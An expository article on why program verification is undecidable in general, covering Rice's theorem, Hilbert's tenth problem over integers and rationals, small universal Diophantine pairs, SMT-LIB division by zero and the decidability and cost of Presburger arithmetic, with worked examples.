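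A program can list all the unsafe functions, but no program can list exactly the safe ones. Unlimited time helps only with finding violations by search, and no program can compute in general how far the search must go to rule them out. If another procedure could confirm every safe function, running it alongside the search would decide safety, which is impossible. This argument uses Post's theorem, which says that a set is decidable if one program can list its members and another can list everything else. *Call-by-Value Lambda Calculus as a Model of Computation in Coq* (Forster and Smolka, 2018) proves a version of the theorem in the Coq proof assistant.

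A designer therefore has to give up either completeness or soundness. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) explains that Verus and Dafny, which use an SMT solver to prove programs correct, are sound but incomplete. The same paper treats a set of tests as a verifier that accepts any program that passes them. Such a verifier is unsound because the program may fail on an untested input. Type systems, which check before a program runs that it doesn't mix up different kinds of data, are usually sound and incomplete. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives a function that applies its argument to itself as an example of what they reject. Some designers choose a compromise called "soundiness", in which a tool is sound except for a few known language features that are hard to analyse.

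A sound verifier misses infinitely many safe functions. We could repair V by adding fₘ to a list of functions it accepts as safe, but the repaired verifier is still sound, so the same construction produces another safe function that it misses. No finite number of repairs is enough, because if V missed only finitely many safe functions, putting them all on the list would make it sound and complete, which we have just seen is impossible. This holds even if nobody knows which functions belong on the list, since the contradiction only requires that the list exists.

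This result does not show how often a verifier will fail on the code people write. The function fₘ encodes a run of the verifier on a description of itself as one enormous polynomial, which a programmer is unlikely to write by accident.

### Proofs from axioms

Suppose a system of axioms is consistent (it does not lead to a contradiction), is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and has theorems that a program can list. The previous section showed that at least one equation has no solution even though the system cannot prove it has none. We can treat such a system as a verifier that answers "safe" when it finds a proof that D = 0 has no solution.

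Such a verifier is sound. If D = 0 had a solution, the system could prove this by substituting the solution and calculating. If it could also prove that no solution exists, it would be inconsistent.

The argument about repairs therefore applies, and there are infinitely many unsolvable equations that the system cannot prove unsolvable, as Poonen also shows. If we add as an axiom that one of these equations has no solution, the stronger system still cannot prove this for others.

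This limit also applies to ZFC, the set theory that most mathematicians accept as a foundation. If ZFC is consistent and what it proves about integers is true, as Poonen assumes, then one could in principle write down a polynomial for which ZFC can prove neither that it has an integer zero nor that it has none. The polynomial must have none, because ZFC could prove that a zero exists by checking it. This argument assumes that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The argument is therefore not a proof in ZFC that the polynomial has no zero, and there is no contradiction.

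Carl and Moroz (2012), in *On a diophantine representation of the predicate of provability*, constructed a Diophantine equation that is solvable if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. The size of such an equation depends heavily on how one writes the axioms. *Diophantine Modeling of Provability in Algebraic Logic*, by Formisano, Gavazzi and Omodeo, describes a polynomial for NBG, a theory closely related to ZFC. The polynomial has a parameter a, and it has a zero exactly when a is the code number of a theorem. Carl and Moroz's construction for NBG takes 3,639,528 variables and a degree of at least 364. Formisano, Gavazzi and Omodeo reduce this to 4,000 variables and degree 108 by using a more compact logical language and a different list of axioms.

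We can turn their polynomial into a function by setting a to the code number of a contradiction and asserting that the result is not zero. The function would have 4,000 inputs and no loops, and it would be safe exactly when NBG is consistent. A verifier that reasons from the axioms of NBG could prove it safe only if those axioms are inconsistent, in which case the function is not safe.

### Rice's theorem

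So far the requirement has been that an assertion never fails, but nearly every other question about what programs do is also undecidable. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs, a result known as Rice's theorem. A property is semantic if it depends only on which inputs a program stops on and what it outputs. "Returns 0 for every input" is semantic, while "contains an if statement" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

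The usual proof starts from the halting problem, but Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, starts from Hilbert's tenth problem. Let e₁ be a program that has the property and e₀ one that lacks it. For each polynomial D, Brossard constructs two programs, S₁ and S₀. Both first search all combinations of natural numbers for a zero of D. If they find one, S₁ then behaves like e₁ and S₀ behaves like e₀.

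Suppose an algorithm could decide the property, outputting 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". We run it on both programs and subtract its output for S₀ from its output for S₁.

- If D has a zero, S₁ does the same as e₁ and S₀ does the same as e₀. The answers are 1 and 0, and the difference is 1.
- If D has no zero, both programs search forever on every input. Since they behave identically, the algorithm must give the same answer for both, and the difference is 0.

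We could use the difference to determine, for every D, whether D has a zero. No algorithm can do this, so no algorithm can decide the property.

Brossard's example is the property of halting, with D = x² − y² − z² − 1. The program e₁ halts at once, and e₀ runs forever. D is zero at x = 1, y = 0, z = 0, so S₁ finds this zero and halts, while S₀ finds it and loops forever. Applying the theorem to this property shows that the halting problem is undecidable.

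Brossard also wrote a short C program, undecidable.c, that takes a polynomial as input, searches for a zero in the natural numbers and stops if it finds one. It stops at (1, 0, 0) for the example polynomial and runs forever for x₁² + 1, which clearly has no zero. But no analysis tool can correctly predict for every polynomial whether the program will stop. The program uses integers of unlimited size because a fixed-width counter would run out of values before the search could cover all natural numbers.

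Textbook proofs of Rice's theorem split into two cases, depending on whether a program that always runs forever has the property. Brossard's proof doesn't need this split, because it only matters that S₁ and S₀ get the same answer. Brossard presents this as a step towards a constructive proof, one that doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Brossard has also checked the argument in Rocq.

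This proof still relies on a self-referential argument at an earlier stage, although Brossard describes the undecidability of halting as following from arithmetic instead of from a program that refers to itself. The proof takes the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem from the library of Larchey-Wendling and Forster, who derive it from the halting problem.

Forster and Smolka had already given a constructive, computer-checked proof of Rice's theorem in 2018, for a small programming language. Their proof considers separately the cases where the program that runs forever has the property and where it doesn't. This is still constructive, because an algorithm that could decide the property would settle which case holds. Brossard adds a direct route from polynomials to the properties of programs.

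Forster and Smolka prove a stronger result for some semantic properties. If a program that always runs forever has the property and some other program lacks it, no algorithm can confirm every program that has it. "Never returns a wrong answer" is such a property, because a program that runs forever returns no answer at all. It is therefore not even semi-decidable for programs in general, just as safety is not for the loop-free functions above.

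Rice's theorem does not cover those loop-free functions, because its proof needs programs that can search without limit, as S₁ and S₀ do. In a language without loops, some semantic properties, such as halting, are trivial because every program stops. Others are decidable, such as whether two straight-line programs built from addition, subtraction and multiplication always agree. *Propose, Solve, Verify* cites Rice's theorem to explain why tools like Verus and Dafny are incomplete. The explanation is correct for the languages these tools check, but the MRDP theorem shows that removing loops would not solve the problem if the language still had multiplication and integers of unlimited size.

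### Single programs and restricted classes

None of these results prevents us from checking a particular program. For the purchasing rule from the first section, we have to show that u + p is at most 1001 whenever u and p are at least 1 and u·p is at most 1000. Since u − 1 and p − 1 are both at least 0, so is their product:

(u − 1)(p − 1) = u·p − u − p + 1 ≥ 0

Therefore u + p ≤ u·p + 1 ≤ 1001, so the rule is safe for integers of any size. The proof takes two lines, although the rule belongs to an undecidable class.

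Even when one system of axioms cannot prove that a function is safe, another may be able to. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the function for Carl and Moroz's equation is safe, but ZFC with the additional axiom "ZFC is consistent" can. To trust that proof, we need good reason to believe the new axiom.

A restricted class of programs can also be decidable even if it lies inside an undecidable one. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses this distinction in ranking verifiers of language models' reasoning from L0 to L5. The top level is a single verifier that is complete for arbitrary properties and inputs, which the paper rules out partly because of Rice's theorem. Completeness is possible at L3 and L4, where a verifier only has to handle a restricted class. A designer can then require programmers, or an AI system, to keep their code within that class and reject everything else. This will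 exclude some safe programs, and how much this matters depends on whether they can be rewritten in a form the verifier accepts.

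## How simple can an equation be and still belong to an undecidable class?

A designer who restricts code so that a verifier can be complete has to know which restrictions are enough. A Diophantine equation is simpler if it has fewer unknowns or a lower degree. The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so x²y has degree 3. Allowing fractions or real numbers as solutions also changes the question, and with real numbers it becomes decidable.

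### The number of unknowns

Equations with one unknown form a decidable class, because the coefficients limit how large a solution can be. For example, zero does not solve z³ = 2z + 5, so any integer solution has |z| ≥ 1. Then |2z + 5| is at most 2|z|² + 5|z|², so |z|³ ≤ 7|z|² and |z| ≤ 7. None of the integers from −7 to 7 works, so the equation has no integer solution. In general, no solution has an absolute value larger than the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients except the leading one (Sun, 2026, *On Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the Integers with Few Unknowns*). *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (Bayer, David and colleagues, 2025) mentions a quicker test. Since z(z² − 2) = 5, any solution must divide 5, which leaves only 1, −1, 5 and −5 to try.

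An equation with two unknowns may have no largest solution. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, including (3, 2), (17, 12) and (99, 70). Mathematicians have algorithms for some kinds of equations with two unknowns, but not for all.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation with 9 or more integer unknowns has a solution. Zhi-Wei Sun lowered the number to 9 in 2026, from the 11 he had announced in 1992. For natural-number unknowns, he lowered it to 8 from the 9 that Matiyasevich had reached in 1975. These results leave open whether the classes with 2 to 8 integer unknowns are decidable.

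The counts for integers and natural numbers differ because replacing natural-number unknowns with integer ones takes extra unknowns. Writing each natural number as a sum of four squares, as Lagrange's theorem allows, multiplies the number of unknowns by four. Three integers per natural number are enough, because an integer m is at least 0 exactly when m = x² + y² + z² + z for some integers x, y and z. For example, 7 = 1² + 0² + 2² + 2. In 1992 Sun found a way to turn n natural-number unknowns into 2n + 2 integer ones. Applied to Matiyasevich's 9 unknowns, this gives 20, so reaching 11 and then 9 integer unknowns required constructions designed for integers from the start.

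### Universal pairs

A fixed number of unknowns and a fixed degree are enough for every listable set, which Kreisel had doubted. One program can run all the others, so the relation "program a lists the number x" is itself listable. By the MRDP theorem, a single polynomial equation U(a, x, z₁, …, zₘ) = 0 defines this relation. Fixing a gives an equation for the set that program a lists, with at most m unknowns and at most the degree of U.

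A number of unknowns and a degree form a universal pair if equations within these two limits can define every listable set of natural numbers. The halting set K is one of these sets, so the equations within the limits of any universal pair form an undecidable class. The table gives some known universal pairs.

| Unknowns | Range over | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | natural numbers | 4 |
| 47 | natural numbers | 4 |
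| 11 | integers | about 1.7·10⁶³ |
| 9 | integers | 200,192·5⁴⁷ + 44,296, about 1.4·10³⁸ |
| 8 | natural numbers | 50,048·5⁴⁷ + 11,456, about 3.6·10³⁷ |

James Jones proved the pair with 58 unknowns in 1982. The pair with 11 comes from Bayer and colleagues, and the other three come from Sun. Sun's pair with 9 integer unknowns has both fewer unknowns and a lower degree than the pair with 11. All these degrees are upper limits, so smaller ones may be enough.

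The degree rises so steeply because every method for saving unknowns makes the polynomial more complicated. One method packs many unknowns into the digits of a single large number, much as the proof of the MRDP theorem packs the steps of a program into digits. Another, by Matiyasevich and Robinson, combines several conditions into one. Suppose an equation requires two numbers A and B to be squares. The obvious way is to write A = r² and B = s², which takes two unknowns. Instead, we can use a single unknown m and multiply together the four expressions

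m ± √A ± U√B, where U = 1 + A² + B².

Multiplying this out removes the square roots and leaves an ordinary polynomial. It is zero for some integer m exactly when A and B are both squares. If A = 4 and B = 9, then U = 98, and m = 2 + 98·3 = 296 makes one of the factors zero. Combining the conditions this way saves one unknown, but the polynomial has degree 4 in m, and each further condition doubles that degree.

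Bayer and colleagues derived a formula that converts any universal pair for natural numbers into one with 11 integer unknowns. Applied to Jones's pair, which has 58 unknowns and degree 4, the formula gives a degree whose size comes mostly from the factor (2 × 4 + 1)⁵⁸⁺¹ = 9⁵⁹. The degree was still wrong in their first submission because they had copied intermediate results by hand into another program. They became confident of the correct value only after checking the whole calculation in Isabelle. The check assumes that Jones's pair is universal.

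### Reducing the degree to four

Thoralf Skolem showed that one can bring any Diophantine equation down to degree 4 by adding unknowns. Take x³y² = 72, which has degree 5. We introduce a new unknown for each intermediate result and get four short equations:

a = x², b = a·x, c = y², b·c = 72.

None of these has a degree above 2. Adding up squares, as in the proof of the MRDP theorem, combines them into a single equation:

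(a − x²)² + (b − a·x)² + (c − y²)² + (b·c − 72)² = 0

Squaring doubles the degree, so the result has degree 4. The values of x and y determine the new unknowns (x = 2 and y = 3 give a = 4, b = 8 and c = 9), so the new equation has exactly as many solutions as the old one. This works for every equation, so an algorithm that could decide whether any equation of degree 4 has a solution would also solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible.

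The step before the squares matters more for verifiers because it shows that systems of quadratic equations are already undecidable. A violation condition is usually such a system, since it consists of several constraints that must hold together. Limiting each constraint to multiplying at most two variables would therefore not make these conditions decidable.

Quartic equations, those of degree 4, remain undecidable even if we know in advance that each has at most one solution. The usual constructions do not have this property. For example, Cantone and Omodeo (2026), in *On the proof of the Diophantine singlefold-ness conjecture*, consider the statement that two natural numbers a and b are different, written as

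(a − b − x − 1)(b − a − y − 1) = 0.

If a is larger than b, the first factor determines x, but y can be any natural number, so there are infinitely many solutions. The authors repair this by forcing the unused unknown to be zero:

((a − b − x − 1)² + y)((b − a − y − 1)² + x) = 0

In 1974 Matiyasevich proved that every listable set has an equation with exactly one solution for each member, if unknowns may appear in exponents. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that ordinary polynomials are enough. Cantone and Omodeo simplify that proof and derive the result about quartic equations. For the halting set, such an equation has one solution if program n stops and none if it does not, and no algorithm can tell the two cases apart for every n. So even when a function is guaranteed to fail on at most one input, no algorithm can decide in general whether it fails at all.

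### Quadratic and cubic equations

A single quadratic equation is much easier to decide than a system of them. Carl Ludwig Siegel, and later Fritz Grunewald and Dan Segal, found algorithms that decide every quadratic equation with any number of unknowns. The solutions can still be too large to find by trial. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive integers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980.

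Degree 3 is the unsettled case between the decidable and undecidable degrees. According to Grechuk and Ratcliffe (2026), in *On the shortest open cubic equations*, cubic equations with at most two unknowns are decidable, but for three or more unknowns, nobody has found an algorithm or proved that none exists. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, lists results on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers and on equations with at most one solution, but none on cubic equations.

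Grechuk and Ratcliffe work through individual cubic equations in order of length, roughly the number of symbols needed to write them. A computer can settle many of the short ones. For example, 2xyz + 1 = 0 has no integer solution because its left-hand side is always odd. But checking remainders cannot rule out x²y + 2y + 1 = 0, because its left-hand side can be made divisible by any positive integer. The equation still has no integer solution, because y would have to equal −1/(x² + 2), which lies strictly between −1 and 0.

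Other short equations took years to resolve. Searches for small solutions of y² + 10xyz + x³ − x − 2 = 0 and two similar equations found none, but mathematicians discovered large solutions in 2024. That left 7x³ + 2y³ = 3z² + 1 as the shortest open case, and Grechuk and Ratcliffe proved in 2026 that it has no solution. Their proof compares the prime factors of the two sides.

Suppose a prime p other than 2 and 7 divides the left-hand side of 7x³ + 2y³ = 3z² + 1. Multiplying that side by 4 shows that 28x³ and (−2y)³ leave the same remainder when divided by p. If 28 does not leave the same remainder as any cube, this is possible only when p divides both x and y. We can then take a factor of p³ out of 7x³ + 2y³ and repeat the argument, so p divides the left-hand side a number of times that is a multiple of three. But the law of cubic reciprocity, a theorem about which numbers leave the same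 remainder as a cube, implies that for any solution, some prime that meets these conditions, including the one on 28, divides 3z² + 1 a number of times that is not a multiple of three. The two sides therefore cannot be equal. To apply the law, the full proof uses a larger number system that also contains the complex cube roots of 1.

Five equations of the next length were still open in May 2026. One of them gives this function:

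```
def check(x, y, z):
    assert y*y*z + y*z*z != x**3 + x*x + 3*x - 1
```

Nobody knew whether any integers make this assertion fail. Sums of three cubes, the subject of some famous computer searches, also belong to this class.

In *Considering the Satisfiability of Cubic Diophantine Equations*, Rosko (2026) withdraws the claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that a single cubic equation can express whether a statement has a proof. This would have shown that cubic equations are undecidable. For each limit k on the size of a proof, Rosko constructs a cubic equation with bounded variables that is solvable exactly when the statement has a proof within that limit. Each of these equations is decidable, because one can try all values within the bounds. To cover proofs of any size, Rosko needed a computable way to choose a large enough k for each statement. No such method exists, because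 we could use it to decide whether any statement has a proof by choosing k and searching, and this is undecidable for the systems of axioms in question.

Systems of cubic equations are undecidable, since systems of quadratic ones are. Rosko calculates that Jones's quartic equation becomes a system of degree at most 3 with 1,769 unknowns, the original 58 plus one for each of the 1,711 products of two of them. Summing the squares of these equations combines them into one, but the result can have degree 6, so this method does not produce a single cubic equation.

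### Real numbers

If solutions may be any real numbers, the question is decidable for every degree and every number of unknowns. Alfred Tarski proved this for all statements built from polynomial equations and inequalities, including those with "for all" and "there exists". His method removes one unknown at a time. For example, a real x with x² + bx + c = 0 exists exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, a condition that does not contain x. Repeating such steps eventually leaves a statement about particular numbers, which can be checked by calculation. The same step fails in this example when b, c and x must be integers. An integer x exists exactly when b² − 4c is a perfect square, and expressing that condition as b² − 4c = y² replaces the unknown x with a new unknown y.

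Every integer is a real number, so if an equation has no real solution, it has no integer solution either. A verifier can therefore treat integer variables as real ones and still be sound. A procedure for real numbers can confirm that the purchasing rule is safe, because the proof uses only (u − 1)(p − 1) ≥ 0, which also holds when u and p are real numbers of at least 1.

The converse fails, because a real solution need not consist of integers. Suppose the company also requires that no order of at least 2 units at a price of at least 2 dollars costs exactly 997 dollars. This always holds for whole units and whole-dollar prices because 997 is prime, but real numbers allow a violation, such as 2 units at 498.50 dollars each. A verifier that handles only real numbers would have to return "unknown" or raise a false alarm.

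### Rational numbers

Rational numbers, the fractions of integers, lie between the integers and the real numbers, and Hilbert's question was open for them until 2026. An algorithm for integers would also have given one for rationals. For example, x² + y² = 5 has a rational solution exactly when a² + b² = 5d² has an integer solution with d ≥ 1, where d is a common denominator of x and y. But an algorithm for rationals would not necessarily give one for integers, so the MRDP theorem, which rules out an algorithm for integers, did not settle the question. Koymans and Pagano's theorem about finitely generated number systems did not settle it either, because no finite set of fractions generates all the others by addition and multiplication alone.

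In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the problem is also undecidable for rational numbers. The proof relies on two other results about elliptic curves and related objects, which OpenAI released the same day. *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ* (Bhargava and Burungale, 2026) adapts the approach to avoid these two results and proves the stronger statement that the integers are Diophantine within the rationals. This means that some polynomial equation with a parameter q has a rational solution exactly when q is an integer. If we take any equation in integers and add a copy of this equation for each unknown, we therefore get a system that has a rational solution exactly when the original equation has an integer one.

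The proof represents integers as points on an elliptic curve. Cantone and Omodeo give the example y² = x³ − 74, which contains the point G = (99, 985). The line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that third point across the x-axis gives their sum. Adding a point to itself uses the tangent instead. On this curve every point with rational coordinates is a multiple of G, so each nonzero integer j corresponds to exactly one point jG. Zero corresponds to an extra point "at infinity".

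Bhargava and Burungale use a similar curve. Adding points adds the corresponding integers, and the formula for this is already polynomial. Multiplication is harder, but since 2mn = (m + n)² − m² − n², the equations only need to express that one integer is the square of another. Most of the proof is about this step.

The remaining step is to recognise integers among the ordinary fractions. If a fraction q with denominator n is not an integer, it differs from every integer by at least 1/n. For example, 7/3 is 1/3 away from 2 and 2/3 away from 3. Bhargava and Burungale require q to lie in an interval that also contains an integer, and add an equation that has a solution only if the interval is shorter than 1/n. Then q must equal that integer.

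Their result implies that equations of degree 4 are undecidable over the rationals for some fixed number of unknowns, but they do not calculate this number. *38 Unknowns for Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the Rationals* (Sun, 2026) shows that 38 unknowns are enough if the degree is unlimited. Of these, 32 are coordinates of 16 points on an elliptic curve. Expressing the condition that a given fraction is an integer is a separate problem. *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (Sun, 2026) reduces the number of extra unknowns this takes from 221 to 26, and Sun and Li later reduced it to 19. Using 19 extra unknowns for each of nine integer unknowns would take 9 × 20 = 180 unknowns in total, so the bound of 38 depends on a more direct construction.

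*On Hilbert's Tenth Problem over Quadratic Fields* (Sun, 2026) proves the same bound of 38 unknowns for the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are rational, and for the systems that use √3 or √6 instead. *On Hilbert's Tenth Problem for Number Fields* (Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) covers every system formed by adding one square root to the rationals, but it assumes the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two integers and their sum.

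Programmers therefore cannot avoid the limit by using exact fractions, such as Python's Fraction type. The verification problems for code that adds and multiplies fractions of unlimited size form another undecidable class.

### Division by zero

A small detail in a language's definition can also make decidable real arithmetic undecidable. SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, allows division by zero in real arithmetic. The standard does not fix the result, so a solver may use any value for x/0, as long as it always uses the same value for the same x. *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable* (Jovanović, 2026) shows that formulas can use this freedom to define the integers.

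The construction adds two conditions to a formula:

- for every real x, x/0 + 1 = (x + 1)/0;
- for every real x with 0 ≤ x < 1, x/0 = 0.

The second condition fixes x/0 for numbers between 0 and 1, and the first extends this to all other numbers in steps of 1. For instance, 0.5/0 must be 0, so 1.5/0 must be 1 and 2.5/0 must be 2. In this formula, x/0 must therefore be x rounded down to an integer, so a/0 = a holds exactly when a is an integer.

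Any Diophantine equation can now be written as a formula about real numbers. Jovanović's example is a³ + b³ = c³, together with a/0 = a, b/0 = b, c/0 = c and the two conditions above. A solver that always gave a correct "sat" or "unsat" for such formulas would solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

The construction needs statements about every real x and division by something other than a nonzero constant. Most published test problems in this part of SMT-LIB divide only by constants, and such problems are decidable. Jovanović suggests either giving x/0 a fixed value, as SMT-LIB does for bit-vectors, or moving division by variables into a separate category. The second option would require reclassifying many existing test problems.

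Fixing the value of x/0 closes this gap, but any operation that rounds real numbers down creates the same problem. If a language has real arithmetic and a floor function, the condition "x equals its own floor" defines the integers directly.

### High degrees and ordinary code

Degrees such as 10³⁸ are so high because the equations have very few unknowns. Code usually has many, since each assignment adds one to the violation condition, and even a short function can have dozens. Its constraints typically have a low degree, often with just one product of two variables per line. Systems of this kind are undecidable even without high powers, so undecidability also affects equations that come from ordinary code.

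The equations need not be long either. *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* (2026) notes that Jones's quartic equation with 58 unknowns can be evaluated in at most 100 arithmetic operations. A function that does this and asserts that the result is not zero would fit on a page or two. The undecidable family of functions from the previous section can take this form, with only a few constants differing between functions. So can the safe function that a given verifier misses. Its constants then encode the description of the verifier and can be extremely large.

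Even a degree of 10³⁸ does not require a long program, because 127 lines that each square the previous result raise a number to the power 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7·10³⁸. For an input of 2, however, the result has more than 10³⁷ decimal digits, which is too many for any computer to store.

Classes of much smaller equations may also be undecidable, since the bounds only reflect what researchers have proved so far. The single equation for the purchasing rule, for example, has degree 4 and six natural-number unknowns. Nobody has proved that the class of such equations is undecidable, and nobody has found an algorithm that decides it. The purchasing rule is still easy to check because its violation condition has no solution even in the real numbers, a fact that does not follow from its degree and number of unknowns.

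## What does restricting code to linear arithmetic make decidable?

Systems of quadratic equations over the integers are undecidable, so limiting the degree helps a verifier only if it rules out all products of variables. That leaves linear integer arithmetic, which has addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. It is decidable for any number of variables, even when formulas contain the quantifiers "for every integer" and "there is an integer". With these quantifiers, it is called Presburger arithmetic.

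A violation condition usually needs no quantifiers, because the check is only whether some values of its variables satisfy it, but other requirements do need them. Suppose a supplier sells screws in packs of 3 and 5. The statement "for every y > 7 there are natural numbers s and t with y = 3s + 5t" means that the supplier can fill every order of more than 7 screws exactly. It is true, since 8 = 3 + 5, 9 = 3 + 3 + 3 and 10 = 5 + 5, and adding packs of 3 to these gives every larger number.

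### Presburger's theorem and Cooper's algorithm

Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Alfred Tarski in Warsaw, presented the result at a conference in September 1929. He wanted to show that his axioms for addition are complete, meaning that they prove every statement of this kind or its negation. His proof is also an algorithm for deciding which is true. Stansifer (1984), in *Presburger's Article on Integer Arithmetic*, recounts that Martin Davis programmed the algorithm in 1954 on a computer with 1,024 words of memory. Davis's program was probably the first to prove theorems.

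The algorithm works by quantifier elimination. Like Tarski's method for real numbers, it replaces each "there is an x such that …" with an equivalent formula that does not contain x. It handles "for every x" the same way, because that means there is no x for which the rest is false.

Over the integers, "there is an x with y = 2x" means that y is even, which no combination of linear inequalities about y can express. Presburger therefore allowed formulas to include the condition that a constant divides an expression, as in "2 divides y".

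Most textbooks now teach a version David Cooper published in 1972. Suppose we want to know for which values of a and b there is an integer x such that 2x > a and 3x < b.

1. Multiply the inequalities so that x has the same coefficient in both. This gives 6x > 3a and 2b > 6x.
2. Write z for 6x. We now need a z with 3a < z < 2b that is divisible by 6.
3. If any such z exists, the smallest multiple of 6 above 3a also works. It must be one of the six numbers from 3a + 1 to 3a + 6.
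4. Put these six numbers in place of z. The result is "6 divides 3a + j and 2b > 3a + j" for at least one j from 1 to 6.

The test no longer contains x, so for given a and b we only have to check six cases. With a = 5 and b = 9, the candidates run from 16 to 21. The only multiple of 6 among them is 18, which is not less than 2b = 18, so the test fails and no integer x satisfies both 2x > 5 and 3x < 9. The real number x = 2.75 satisfies both, since 2x = 5.5 and 3x = 8.25. If b is 10 instead, the case j = 3 succeeds and gives x = 3.

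A formula may contain several lower limits on x, and which is largest can depend on the other variables, so the algorithm tries the numbers just above each one. If there are only upper limits, it counts down from those, and if there are no limits, it tries one value for each possible remainder. Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* gives the general formula.

Presburger's original version is slower because it first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives. If a formula joins 20 conditions of the form "A or B" with "and", this list has 2²⁰ entries, more than a million. Cooper's version avoids that step. Chaieb and Nipkow's *Proof Synthesis and Reflection for Linear Arithmetic* describes an implementation for proof assistants that produces a proof as it runs, so users do not have to trust the program.

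Even Cooper's formulas can grow very quickly because each elimination multiplies the number of cases. *Algebraic Reasoning Meets Automata in Solving Linear Integer Arithmetic (Technical Report)* (2024) notes that many people consider quantifier elimination impractical for this reason and describes a technique in some modern solvers as a "lazy" form of Cooper's algorithm.

J. Richard Büchi found a different method in 1960. It represents a formula as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the binary digits of all the variables together, one position at a time. The automaton for i + j = k has only two states, one for a carry and one for no carry. Haase reports that on small pack-size problems like the one with the screws, a straightforward implementation of this method was orders of magnitude faster than the quantifier elimination in Z3.

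### What the answers cost

Without quantifiers, the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

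The natural certificate for a violation condition is a list of values that makes the condition true. This certificate is short only if the values are short. *Integer Linear-Exponential Programming in NP by Quantifier Elimination* (Chistikov, Mansutti and Starchak, 2024) points out that ensuring this is the hard part of the proof, because each variable has infinitely many possible values.

The equation 3x = 5y + 1 shows why small solutions exist. Its solutions in natural numbers are (2, 1), (7, 4), (12, 7) and so on, each larger than the one before by (5, 3). The pair (5, 3) solves 3x = 5y, the same equation without its constant. We can therefore reduce any larger solution to (2, 1) by repeatedly subtracting (5, 3).

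Every system of linear equations in natural numbers has a finite set of such steps. Haase cites Loïc Pottier's limit on their size. If the absolute values of the coefficients in each equation add up to at most s, and r of the equations are independent, no number in a step has to be larger than (1 + s)ʳ. For 3x = 5y the limit is 9, and the largest number in the step is 5. A number of this size has roughly r times as many digits as 1 + s, so it is short enough to write down. Treating the constants as coefficients of one more unknown gives a similar limit for the smallest solutions. Polynomial equations have no computable limit of this kind, because searching up to it would decide whether any given equation has a solution, and no algorithm can do that for all of them.

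A violation of a linear condition always has a short certificate. Nobody has found certificates that short for every safe program, so a proof that linear code is safe may be long, even though an algorithm can always find one. If the number of variables is fixed, for example at three, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a violation exists, however large the constants are.

Quantifiers make the problem much harder. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every algorithm for Presburger arithmetic needs at least 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas of length n, where c is a fixed constant. When cn reaches 10, this is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Cooper's algorithm can take triply exponential time, one exponential more than this bound. The formulas that take this long switch many times between "for every" and "there is". *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and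 the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) shows that a fixed limit on the number of switches reduces the running time by roughly one exponential. The statement about packs of screws has only one switch, and Haase remarks that formulas with many switches are rare in practice.

### How squaring brings multiplication back

Linear arithmetic becomes undecidable if we add a single function that squares a number. Konieczny (2024), in *Decidability of extensions of Presburger arithmetic by generalised polynomials*, gives the reason, which is the same identity that Bhargava and Burungale use for rational numbers:

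2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y².

Squares and addition are enough to express multiplication, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². For x = 3 and y = 4, the right-hand side is 49 − 9 − 16 = 24, twice the product. A language that forbids x * y but allows x * x can therefore still express any polynomial equation, and by the MRDP theorem no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution.

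Even a test for whether a number is a perfect square is enough. Büchi asked in the 1970s whether linear constraints with such a test are decidable. To get multiplication back, one has to express y = x² using the test alone. If y = x², then

y, y + 2x + 1, y + 4x + 4, y + 6x + 9 and y + 8x + 16

are the squares of x, x + 1, x + 2, x + 3 and x + 4. Büchi needed the converse, that all five can be squares only if y = x². Four would not be enough. For x = 246 and y = 36, the first four numbers are 36, 529, 1024 and 1521, which are the squares of 6, 23, 32 and 39, although 36 is not the square of 246. The fifth number is 2020, which is not a square.

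Xiao (2024), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for systems of diagonal quadratic forms, and Büchi's problem*, proved that any sequence of five integer squares whose second differences all equal 2 must be the squares of consecutive integers. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system of equations has an integer solution, even if every variable appears only as a square and no two variables are multiplied together, as in 3x² + 5y² − z² = 7.

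*On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* proves, however, that conditions with a single variable remain decidable even with tests for squares, cubes and all higher powers. With three variables, such conditions can express whether there is a box whose sides and diagonals all have integer lengths, a question mathematicians have been unable to answer for three centuries.

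### Extensions that remain decidable

Some additions to linear arithmetic are harmless, and others are harmless only without quantifiers.

| Addition to linear arithmetic | Without quantifiers | With quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| none | NP-complete | decidable, at least doubly exponential time |
| division and remainder by constants | NP-complete | decidable, at least doubly exponential time |
| "x divides y" for variables x and y | decidable, NEXP-complete | undecidable |
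| the function 2ˣ | NP-complete | decidable, but extremely slow |
| tests for powers of 2 and powers of 3 | decidable | undecidable |
| a test for perfect squares | undecidable | undecidable |

Linear arithmetic can already express division by a constant. For example, q is x divided by 7, rounded down, exactly when 7q ≤ x < 7q + 7, and the remainder is x − 7q.

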